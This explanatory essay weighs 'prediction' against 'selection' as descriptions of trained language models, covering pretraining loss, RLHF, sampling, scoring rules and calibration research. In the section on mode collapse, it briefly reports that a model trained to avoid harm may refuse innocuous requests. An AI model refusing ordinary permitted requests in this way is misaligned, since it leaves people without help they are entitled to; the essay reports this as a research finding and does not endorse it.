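# Selection or prediction: how to describe what trained language models do

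## How language models are made, and the dispute over what to call what they do

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. These models are usually described as "next-token predictors". A token is a piece of text, about as long as a short word, that the model reads and writes as one unit. Several writers now argue that this description fits only the early part of a model's training. Some essays on AI safety, linguistics and evolutionary theory use a rival word, "selection", because training favours some behaviours over others and producing text involves picking some outputs out of many. Judging between the two words requires knowing roughly how developers make these models.

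### Pretraining

The core of a language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution. After "I do not like green eggs and", a network might give "ham" a probability of 0.5 and "bacon" 0.05, and spread the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens.

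A new network has random parameters and returns useless probabilities. Pretraining, the first stage of training, improves them. Dalvi (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word*, uses the green-eggs line to show how. The training program cuts the sentence into pairs, each holding the words so far and the word that came next: "I" goes with "do", "I do" with "not", and so on up to "ham". For each pair it computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

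$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on "ham" costs about 0.69. A network that gave "ham" only 0.05 would pay about 3.00, and one that was certain of "ham" would pay nothing. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure that goes by the name of gradient descent, and moves on to more text. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the average loss is

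$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The network also assigns a probability to any whole text, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. If the three tokens of a short reply get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.09. This matters because later stages of training work on whole replies.

A network that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, including a question. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. The model continued mid-sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Dalvi similarly notes that GPT-3, when asked for an article about American football, might extend the request into one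 about football's influence on television.

### Training on the model's own outputs

All training after pretraining is called post-training. Developers often begin it with instruction tuning, in which they collect requests with good replies and train the model on the replies. The loss function stays the same, as Dalvi points out, and only the text changes. Instruction tuning also uses much less text than pretraining: FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, was trained on about 250 million tokens at this stage after 2.49 trillion in pretraining, or about one for every ten thousand.

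Reinforcement learning departs further from pretraining. The model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares pretraining and reinforcement learning using short pieces of code. Both end in the same operation, which makes a certain token more likely after the tokens before it. That token comes from existing text in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it comes from a sequence the model has just generated, and the adjustment depends on the reward for the whole sequence. McGoldrick's code describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a computer can check the outcome, such as doing a sum or writing code that has to run.

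Where no such check exists, developers can turn to human judgment, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Dalvi goes through it step by step. People rank different outputs for the same prompt, and their rankings serve to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every output a score $r$. Its loss on one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output that the person preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores cost 0.69. A score two points higher for the preferred output costs 0.13, and a score two points lower costs 2.13. So the reward model is a predictor in a quite ordinary sense: it estimates which output a person will like, and the person's choice can show it to be wrong.

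The language model itself then trains on a different quantity, which the program tries to make as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives those of the model before reinforcement learning began. The outputs $y$ are the model's own, and $z$ is text from the pretraining data. The reward $r$ pushes the model towards outputs that people would rate highly. The $\beta$ term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an output has become twice as likely, the logarithm is 0.69, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 that output needs about 0.07 more reward to offset the penalty. The $\gamma$ term adds some ordinary next-token training. Dalvi concludes that only the $\gamma$ term trains next-token prediction directly, that the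 $\beta$ term arguably does so by proxy, and that the reward is a different kind of objective because it applies to a complete output and does not compare it with any existing text.

The rest of this report refers to a simple three-answer example. Suppose a model, when asked a certain question, answers A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1, and only C is correct. In a hundred attempts, it would be right about ten times.

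### From a distribution to a text

The parameters stay fixed after training. To produce a reply, the system feeds the user's request to the network, which outputs a next-token distribution. Separate, much simpler software then samples from this distribution, meaning it draws one token, and appends that token to the text. The system feeds the longer text back into the network and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping condition, usually a special token that marks the end. Developers can adjust the draw, for instance with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, or have the system write several replies and keep the best.

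Much of the quarrel over names comes from running together three things that "what the model does" can refer to.

- **The training process** changes parameters. It runs for weeks or months and then stops.
- **The trained network** is a function from a text to a distribution over next tokens. Berzanskis, in *Executable Language*, compares it to the sine function: the same input always gives the same output.
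- **The whole system** is the network together with the sampling software, any hidden instructions, search tools and filters. This is what a user meets.

A statement can be true of one of these and false of another. For example, the training process does not reply to users, and the network does not draw tokens. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, uses distinctions of this kind to explain popular errors, and gives figures for how much a system's performance can differ from that of its network alone. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, GPT-4 was 32.6 to 49.0 per cent more accurate when the system put retrieved documents into its prompt, even though the network was unchanged. Lin also cites GeneGPT, which connects a model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That comparison is less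 clean because it sets one model with tools against different models without them.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Critics of AI have long called language models glorified autocomplete. In the summer of 2024, *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (Ball, 2024) argued that reinforcement learning refutes them. The dispute resumed in 2026, when Piper replied to a June 2025 article in The Atlantic in which Tyler Austin Harper described language models as making statistical guesses about which word comes next. Piper wrote that this description is true of one stage of training but misleading about any product that readers are likely to have used. In Piper's view, almost all the intelligent behaviour of these products comes from the work that follows pretraining.

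The GPT-2 experiments are the most vivid part of Piper's case, but they prove less than they seem to. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter" to the question about 1880, GPT-2 treated the instruction as part of a sentence to continue, whereas a modern assistant attempts a poem. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is weak by current standards, so some of the contrast comes from the difference in ability. A model can also learn to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which uses the pretraining loss. If that loss is what makes a model a predictor, a model tuned on replies that follow instructions is still one, though of a different sort of text. Piper also observes that an assistant can write deliberately surprising text on request, which would be odd for a machine that could only give the most likely continuation, but surprising text is the most likely thing to follow such a request.

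One of Piper's readers pressed the objection in a comment on the article, arguing that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, and that nearly all the information in the model comes from the base model. FLAN's figure of one token in ten thousand gives the last claim some support, at least for instruction tuning. It doesn't settle much about behaviour, because a small amount of training can change what a model does with knowledge it already has. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten as part of the exchange, treats the emphasis on next-token prediction as a confusion of levels.

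McGoldrick's essay of September 2026 makes a narrower and more defensible claim than Piper's. McGoldrick grants that a language model has the form of a next-token predictor, because it emits tokens one at a time, and that a base model behaves like one. McGoldrick objects to the name once a model has been through reinforcement learning, and explains why with two imaginary chess systems. One has trained on a large database of grandmaster games and, for any position, gives the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other is an idealised engine that has explored every possible game, has calculated the chance of winning from every position, and plays the move with the best chance. "Next-move predictor" is a natural name for the first system but would be a strange one for the second, because there is no record of moves for it to match.

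Dalvi had drawn a similar comparison with AlphaZero, a chess program that improves by playing games and learning from the results. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over possible moves is called a policy, and each move is called an action. Dalvi also treats a language model's tokens as actions, each changing the text that the model responds to next.

The chess comparison separates two goals that a move can serve, but it describes actual language models less well. No language model has explored every possible text. It starts out like the grandmaster imitator and is then trained on a tiny sample of possible texts, with a penalty, in the RLHF formula above, for departing from its earlier behaviour. How far it ends up from the imitator is a matter of degree, and the thought experiment considers only the extreme case. The exhaustive engine also has no use for predicting moves, but it still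 depends on predicting who will win from each position.

Others think the old description still applies after post-training. The forum writer brambleboy holds that language models are still basically predicting what comes next, and adds that this doesn't count against their intelligence. As evidence, brambleboy cites hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, which makes sense if the output is a prediction of what a hypothetical AI assistant might say. *The persona selection model*, from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives a fuller version of this view. On this account, pretraining produces a very sophisticated autocomplete engine that can simulate many characters, and a user talks to one of them, the Assistant. Post-training refines that character, roughly within the range of characters the model could already play, and the autocomplete description stays true. So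 although the paper has "selection" in its title, it still treats prediction as the underlying process. Anthropic is less sure that the account is complete. Post-training also grew substantially longer and more intensive during 2025, and Anthropic is less sure that the account will still hold if this continues, a doubt that partly supports McGoldrick.

Lin's position accommodates most of these observations. Lin considers "next-token predictor" an accurate description of the mechanism, even after post-training, but not a complete account of a deployed system or a reason to call that system trivial. A system that can call tools may use the network's output as an action, get a result back and act again. It then works as a decision-maker, although each call to the network returns a next-token distribution. Lin asks people who make claims about capability to name the system, its tools and its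 sampling settings. This is good advice, but it doesn't settle whether the mechanism itself should be called prediction. Lin calls it that because the output is a probability for each token, whereas McGoldrick and Dalvi care about what those probabilities are supposed to match. After reinforcement learning, the two tests can give different answers.

### The argument for "selection"

To say that "predictor" is incomplete is not yet to offer a better word. McGoldrick suggests none, and Dalvi ends up with "a machine that outputs tokens", which is safe but tells one very little. The case for "selection" as the better word can be put as an argument with four premises:

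1. Training selects among possible behaviours.
2. Producing text selects among possible outputs.
3. After reinforcement learning, there is no existing text that an output forecasts.
4. A description of a system should reflect how the system came about and how it operates.

If all of that is right, "selection" describes a trained language model better than "prediction" does.

No single author seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly discussing other questions, and often objecting to something other than the word "prediction".

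Premise 1 has the most support. The 2022 forum post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that people misunderstand reinforcement learning when they picture a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. The model never receives the reward. The training program uses the reward to decide how to change the parameters, and the model's next attempt starts from the changed parameters. The post suggests that a closer analogy would be asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that did. It contrasts this "lens of selection" with incentives, not prediction. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* develops a similar idea in more detail. It describes selection among "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern is selected when it gains influence over those actions. On this account, reinforcement learning is a selection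 process because it strengthens or weakens patterns according to the consequences of the behaviour they produce.

Both posts are about reinforcement learning. The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, extend the claim to pretraining. They propose replacing the word "learning" with "evolution", because they think "learning" has misled people into treating language models as evidence about how children acquire language. In their analogy, the population is the space of possible parameter settings, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, the training text is the environment, and prediction error is the selection pressure. Pretraining therefore selects for accurate prediction, which is awkward for anyone who wants "selection" to replace "prediction". Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution by blind variation, but gradient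 descent is not blind, because the program computes which way to move. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) responds that a theory of selection can admit biased variation without much harm, as it already does for the breeding of domestic animals.

On premise 2, the sources offer three passing remarks and one mathematical treatment. Berzanskis calls sampling a selection process, Lin writes that each method of drawing tokens "selects from or reshapes" the distribution, and Piper describes assistants as choosing, among possible responses, those that their creators would approve of. Only Riis (2026) bases an argument on the verb, in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, which studies what happens when machine-written text enters the public record and later models train on it. Systems often use external checkers or long chains of reasoning to discard failed attempts before anyone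 sees them. The published text then follows the model's distribution conditional on the continuation surviving. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, but the first leads to an acceptable ending one time in ten and the second nine times in ten. The two tokens then survive in a ratio of 0.08 to 0.18, so the second appears in about 69 per cent of the published texts. Riis adds that the model doesn't have to examine every possible future, since the filtering can happen outside the network. This argument applies to systems with a filter, and it is much less obvious that a single random draw with no filter after it should also be called selection.

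Premise 3, which is McGoldrick's and Dalvi's, is the one that Anthropic and brambleboy would dispute. The word "text" in it matters, because a model's output could predict something other than text. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025) distinguishes two uses of a language model: distribution estimation, which aims to match the frequencies of the text that people produce, and response prediction, which aims to give correct responses. In the three-answer example, if 60 per cent of the people who write about the question say A, then a probability of 0.6 on A is exactly right as an estimate of the text, even though A is the wrong response. The paper still calls the second use "prediction". If a question has a correct answer, a response to it can be right or wrong whether or not anyone has ever written it down, so premise 3 could be true and the output could still forecast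 something. *The behavioral selection model* also gives a reason for caution about the premise, noting that pretraining still substantially shapes the behaviour of current models after reinforcement learning, partly because training can't reward a behaviour that the model never tries.

Premise 4 is a principle of method, and researchers have also used it to support the opposite conclusion. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that understanding language models requires considering what they were trained to do, which is to predict the next word in internet text. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also classify the models by their origin, but conclude that the right description is evolution. The principle therefore cannot settle the dispute until people agree which part of a model's history counts and at what level to describe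 it.

"Selection" and "prediction" can also both apply. The forum essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour selected for its outcome, and describes the cases where selection pressures lead to predictive capacities as the most interesting. Pretraining may well be such a case, since it is a selection process that results in a network that predicts. Premise 1 is about the training process and premise 2 is about the whole system. Neither is directly about the trained network, which is what most people have in mind when they call a language model a predictor. To get from these premises to the conclusion, a defender of "selection" has to show either that the network's probabilities no longer predict anything or that the term should describe something other than the network.

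## What it means to say that a model predicts

People in this dispute use "predict" in at least four senses, and a language model can predict in one sense but not the others. Suppose a model has just read the words "Tomorrow in Leeds it will".

- It has a history of training on a predictive loss. During pretraining, a program scored the network's probabilities against the tokens that came next in existing documents. This is a fact about the past, so later training cannot change it.
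- Its probabilities may estimate the frequencies of real text. If "rain" follows those words in 40 per cent of the weather reports that people write, a probability of 0.4 is right, whatever the weather then does.
- It may hold beliefs about the world, in the sense that something inside the network tracks how wet Leeds is and affects what the model writes.
- It may write a forecast, such as "there is a 70 per cent chance of rain". Anyone can compare a run of such forecasts with the weather.

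Two comments under *Are language models good at making predictions*, a forum post about forecasting, show why a model that matches the frequencies of text may still write imperfect forecasts. One commenter expected the probabilities that a model gives to different endings of a story to be well calibrated, as long as the training data did not favour some kinds of ending, but saw no similar reason for a number that the model writes out to be calibrated. Another pointed out that if people tended to round probabilities to the nearest 10 per cent, a base model would copy the habit. This would help it predict text but limit how good its written forecasts could be.

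Premise 3 of the argument for "selection" is that after reinforcement learning, a model's outputs do not forecast any existing text. This premise concerns only text frequencies. It could be true of a model that has beliefs, writes forecasts and was pretrained.

### Why the pretraining loss rewards an honest estimate

The link between pretraining and text frequencies is mathematical. A scoring rule is a formula for grading stated probabilities against what happens. It is proper if stating the true probabilities gives a forecaster the best average score, and strictly proper if stating any other probabilities gives a worse one. The cross-entropy loss, also known as log loss, is strictly proper.

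Suppose that after a certain text, token $i$ follows with frequency $q_i$, and the network gives it probability $p_i$. The average loss is

$$L(p)=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$$

For every positive number $t$, $\log t\le t-1$, with equality only at $t=1$. Using this to compare a network that gives the exact frequencies with any other network:

$$L(q)-L(p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\;\le\;\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)=\sum_i p_i-\sum_i q_i\;\le\;0$$

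The sums run over the tokens that sometimes follow, so the $q_i$ add up to one and the $p_i$ to at most one. The average loss is lowest when the network gives the exact frequencies, with $p_i=q_i$ for every token, and is higher otherwise.

The rule scores a model against what people write, whether or not it is true. In the three-answer example, suppose that 60 per cent of the people who write about the question say A, 30 per cent say B and 10 per cent say C. A model with those same probabilities has an average loss of about 0.90. A model that gives 0.9 to the correct answer, C, and splits the rest evenly has a loss of about 2.71. Giving 0.9 to A, the most common answer, and splitting the rest evenly also raises the loss, to about 1.26.

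The proof describes the best possible network. A real network has a limited size, and most contexts appear in its training data once or never, so it has to generalise from other texts. The proof doesn't guarantee that it will do this well, so we have to measure whether real base models come close to the best possible network.

### The shopping list

A test from philosophy helps distinguish an estimate from things that look like one. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could match word for word, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If both have butter on them and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing his list, whereas the detective's mistake is in the list itself.

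Anscombe's detective writes his list during the man's shopping trip. A detective who knew the man's habits could write it the night before, and it would still be wrong if it didn't match what the man bought. The earlier list would be a prediction in the ordinary sense, an estimate of something about which there is a fact of the matter. Anscombe used "prediction" more broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as "estimates of the future", and only the last of these corresponds to the detective's list.

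Philosophers often retell the example in terms of repair. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective removes a mismatch by changing the list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. This version doesn't help with language models, because a training program changes the network after every kind of failure. Frost's *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* (2012) argues that the repair version, which philosophers call "direction of fit", also misreads Anscombe. Frost reads the example as separating mistakes in judgment from mistakes in performance, each with its own standard of correctness. So we should ask what would make a model's output a mistake. Frost also holds that things without minds don't make mistakes. If networks have no minds, we can still apply the test by using the standards of the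 people who train and use them.

A base model predicting the next word of a web page is in the detective's position, because that word is already on the page whatever probabilities the network gives. If the network gives "ham" a probability of 0.5 across many such pages and "ham" comes next on only a fifth of them, the error is in the probabilities rather than the pages.

A chatbot's reply is harder to classify because it can fail in either way, or in both at once. Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian recipe and the reply includes ham. Nobody had written the reply beforehand, so the probabilities had no text to match. The reply is bad because the user asked for something else, just as the margarine is wrong because the list has butter on it. But replies also contain statements. If someone asks who was president of the United States in 1880 and the model replies "James Garfield", the reply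 is false because Rutherford Hayes was still in office. This is the detective's kind of mistake, and it is about history rather than text.

The oddest case is a model reading its own text, as it does when a growing reply becomes part of the network's input. Apart from chance, the earlier tokens always match the distributions the network gave for them, because the software drew them from those distributions. Tokens with a probability of 0.2 turn up about a fifth of the time, however badly trained the network was. In the derivation above, $q$ equals $p$ by construction. Since the distributions can't turn out wrong, they aren't estimates of anything. The match can fail only if something else interferes, such as a temperature setting that sharpens the draw or a person who edits the text.

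### The case for "predictor"

The fullest arguments for calling language models predictors date from 2022 and 2023, when writers on AI safety mostly had base models in mind. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, starts from the loss function and argues that training with a proper scoring rule pushes a model to match the process that generated its data. Janus notes that this makes sense only if there is a "ground truth" distribution to compare the model with. Sampling a token, appending it and repeating turns the predictor into a simulator, much as someone who knows the laws of physics can compute how a system would develop from any starting point. In this analogy, the network corresponds to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text, which janus calls simulacra, correspond to the things that obey them. A character can have goals that the network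 doesn't share, since the same network would just as readily simulate the character's enemy.

Janus also explained why a base model often fails to answer questions correctly. The model predicts which token comes next after the question, and the accurate prediction may be a falsehood that people tend to write. Janus further noted that the network never generates text during pretraining, so it has neither the opportunity nor the incentive to make its future inputs easier to predict. Reinforcement learning changes this because the model then trains on its own outputs. Janus listed the effect of such training as an open question.

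Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, connected text frequencies with beliefs about the world. They used a borrowed example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the correct prediction is an image of a safe diamond. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs some representation of the world behind it. Hubinger and colleagues thought it implausible that a capable model would represent only the author of the current text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. On this view, a prompt is evidence that certain text exists, and the model infers what sort of world would contain it. The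 model's output is still an estimate of what the camera would show, which may not match what happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training on human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the humans who wrote it. One example is a hash function, which turns a text into a scrambled code and is easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can produce a web page that prints the code followed by the original text, but a model would have to reverse the function to predict that page. Similarly, people make slips without effort, while a predictor has to work out which slip a given person is about to make. The post also rejects janus's term "simulator", concluding that "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors."

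The hash example shows that predicting text can be harder than writing it, but not that the trained network is a predictor. A reviewer of the post complained that its argument establishes that the training task is a prediction task, while its title makes a claim about the trained network. One reply to the post drew a more precise distinction. A model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting what a person would write. A model asked how a news story will turn out could estimate the outcome directly or generate the reasoning of a person who works through the story step by step, and the loss is the same in both cases. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from having copied good human habits of thought.

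A later comment in the same discussion made a comparison with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A player who wins a third of the games has shown no ability to do this, and nothing about that player can be inferred from the difficulty of perfect play.

For base models, these arguments are strong accounts of what pretraining aims at and why it might give a network beliefs about the world. They were never mainly about products that had been through long reinforcement learning. Looking back on Yudkowsky's post, the reviewer judged that by 2024 it no longer mattered much in practice what a model trained only on human text could do, because developers were also using synthetic data, RLHF and other methods.

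### Points for the right answer

The clearest example of why reinforcement learning should matter is a biased coin, from *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, by Eitan Wagner and Omri Abend. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. A model could respond to it in three ways, each with a different ideal.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. If a model is completing the sentence "The coin landed on", its probabilities should match how often people write "heads" and "tails" there. People write "heads" more often than coins land heads, so the right probability for "heads" could be well above 0.7. If a user wants to know the coin's own probability of landing heads, the right answer is 0.7. If the user wants a guess about an unseen toss, the model should answer "heads" every time, and it will be right 70 per cent of the time. A model that answered "heads"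 70 per cent of the time and "tails" otherwise would be right only 58 per cent of the time, because $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$.

Log loss and a reward for correct guesses favour different distributions. If a guess scores one point when it matches the outcome, the average score is $\sum_i q_i p_i$, which is highest when the model gives all its probability to the most likely outcome. This reward is therefore not a proper scoring rule. In the three-answer example, where only C is correct, the average score is the probability the model gives C, so it is highest when that probability is 1, regardless of the 30 per cent of writers who say B.

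Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers often misread the results. A model that is only 55 per cent sure of someone's date of birth may still do best to give the same date in every reply if it has no better candidate, so how often it gives the date doesn't measure its confidence. On this view, overconfident sampling after post-training is to be expected from a model that aims at good answers. Someone who wants the model's estimate of how likely an event is should ask the model to state it in words.

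A sharp distribution alone doesn't settle premise 3, because a model that is still predicting can produce one. Wagner and Abend point out that a model trained purely on log loss will also concentrate its probability if the replies in its data come from people who were choosing the best answer. For example, nearly everyone who has to guess the toss of a coin that favours heads will say "heads", so a model that outputs "heads" 99 per cent of the time could be predicting people's guesses very accurately. The same might hold after instruction tuning, which keeps the pretraining loss. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether there is a body of text that the model could be matching.

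### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration is one way to measure how far training moves a model from honest estimates. The first well-known comparison was in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to the entry *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* on Calibration Ledger, a website that catalogues such results, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and RLHF made its calibration worse. Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is one token, such as "B".

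*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated in this sense, then among the questions where 70 per cent of its answers agree, the majority answer is correct 70 per cent of the time.

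They also explained why pretraining should lead to this. If a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them, a simple change would reduce its loss: lowering the probability of all the strings in its majority group. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assumed that pretraining makes any easy improvements. This adjustment is easy only if, before writing the first token, the network already has information about which answer it will give. Calibration should therefore hold for base models that answer at once, but it may fail after training with a different loss or when the model reasons at length before it answers.

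The experiments largely supported this. The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including small ones. Many post-trained models were not, and most of these were overconfident. The cleanest comparison was between three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and an instruction-tuned version, both trained only on log loss, were better calibrated. The third, which had also been through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on people's choices between pairs of replies, was significantly miscalibrated.

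This supports the part of premise 3 about direction, that the probabilities drift away from honest estimates once the training signal stops being a proper scoring rule. It does not confirm the whole premise, because the experiments measured calibration against correct answers, and a model can be badly calibrated about answers while predicting text perfectly well. Even the base models, which had been through no reinforcement learning, became underconfident on the mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of their attempts than its accuracy would justify.

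The difference between log loss and other training is also less clear than the Mistral comparison suggests. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared public models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Tuning made the models visibly overconfident, whichever dataset the developers had used. The paper suggests this happened because exam questions differ too much from the tuning data. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities on the training text, but accuracy on other text depends on how the network generalises. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct next token slightly less than full probability, reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy.

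Written confidence, which Wagner and Abend recommend, also has problems. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested the confidence that two OpenAI models reported in words when they labelled texts. Its main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a set of humorously edited headlines, the gap was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano. On a task about how much control a text expresses, it was 0.62 and 0.45. A simple correction curve reduced all four gaps to between 0.005 and 0.031, but calibrated confidence can still carry very little information. On the headlines, the corrected confidence scores had an average squared error of about 0.23, and answering "50 per cent" every time would give 0.25. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it doesn't show how much of the original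 gap came from post-training.

Two recent methods are meant to reverse the loss of calibration. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, without changing the parameters of either. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and the training program rewards correct answers for agreeing with the others and incorrect ones for disagreeing, so that the model's answers will agree when it is right and differ when it is wrong. If this works, the share of matching answers would give a user some indication of how likely the model is to be right, even after reinforcement learning. What the probabilities estimate, if anything, depends on the reward, which need not be for correctness alone.

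### Predicting its own rewarded text

Post-training tends to make a model's outputs less varied, an effect that researchers call mode collapse. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues described it as a well-understood difference between base models and models after reinforcement learning. They explained that once a model finds a way of getting high reward, it stops exploring others that might be just as good. In their example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocuous requests.

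They traced the effect to a difference between two ways of comparing distributions. Write $H$ for the distribution of what people say and $M$ for the model's. Pretraining reduces

$$D(H\,\|\,M)=\sum_i H_i\log\frac{H_i}{M_i}$$

which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that people do say. If human approval works roughly as a measure of how likely a person would be to say something, RLHF reduces $D(M\,\|\,H)$, with the two distributions swapped. That quantity is large when the model says things that people would not, but omissions cost much less. In the three-answer example, with people split 60, 30 and 10, a model that always says A has an infinite penalty by the first measure and a penalty of only 0.51 by the second.

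A model's replies can become more alike while each one covers a wider range of views. Wagner and Abend give the example of a model asked whether the Earth is flat. If its replies matched a survey of Americans, it would say "round" 80 per cent of the time, "flat" 10 per cent of the time and "I'm not sure" the rest, so one user in ten would be told that the Earth is flat. Most users are better served if an assistant gives everyone the same reply, which can mention that some people disagree, even though its replies then no longer match how often people hold each view. Wagner and Abend cite work by Lake and colleagues (2024) in which models shifted in this direction after RLHF.

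Saying that a model predicts some text is informative only if the model's probabilities could fail to match that text. Defenders of the term "predictor" can say that a post-trained model still predicts, but that it now predicts its own rewarded text. Taken literally, this claim doesn't meet the condition, because any model's probabilities match the text it writes itself.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", that RLHF leaves a predictive model in place and changes the condition under which it predicts. If the reward is 1 for a picture with a cat in it and 0 otherwise, then maximising reward amounts to predicting what the camera shows, given that there is a cat. Such a prediction is right or wrong, and someone could check it by sampling from the base model many times, keeping only the outputs that earn the reward, and counting them. Suppose the base model gives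 the correct answer in two wordings, the first with probability 0.08 and the second with 0.02, so that the first makes up 80% of its correct answers. A post-trained model that keeps this split is still estimating how often each wording appears among the base model's correct answers. If it uses the first wording every time, that estimate is wrong, even though every reply is correct.

Mode collapse is evidence of such a miss, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged. A theoretical result favours the hypothesis. If training penalises moving away from the starting model, its ideal end point is the starting distribution reweighted by reward, and the collapse should not happen there. They noted that real training only approximates this ideal, and took the collapse as a hint that the two might differ in other ways. They also found that many rewards don't correspond to any clear condition. A reward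 for pictures that people find beautiful could teach a model to predict a more beautiful world, or the tastes of one rater, or someone who wants the rater's approval. Training might also keep the machinery a model uses to predict a helpful person's choices, discard the rest of the prediction, and use that machinery to choose the model's own actions. They called the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

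The hypothesis gives a definite target when the penalty is in place, because one distribution is then best and a model can be closer to it or further from it. Without the penalty, a reward that only checks correctness gives the same score to every way of dividing the probability among correct answers. An 80 to 20 split between two correct answers scores the same as 100 to 0, so the training objective provides no basis for calling either split more accurate.

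## What it means to say that a process selects

Even if a model's probabilities don't estimate anything after reinforcement learning, "selection" may not be the right word for what the model does. To decide whether it is, we need a definition of selection that excludes some processes. In everyday use, selecting means that somebody chooses. Nobody chooses a model's parameters during training, so the definition can't require a chooser.

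Charles Darwin faced the same difficulty when he borrowed the word "selection" from animal breeders. According to Gibson (2025), many of Darwin's contemporaries thought selection required strict control over which animals reproduced. Darwin argued that it was enough for some members of a population to leave more offspring than others.

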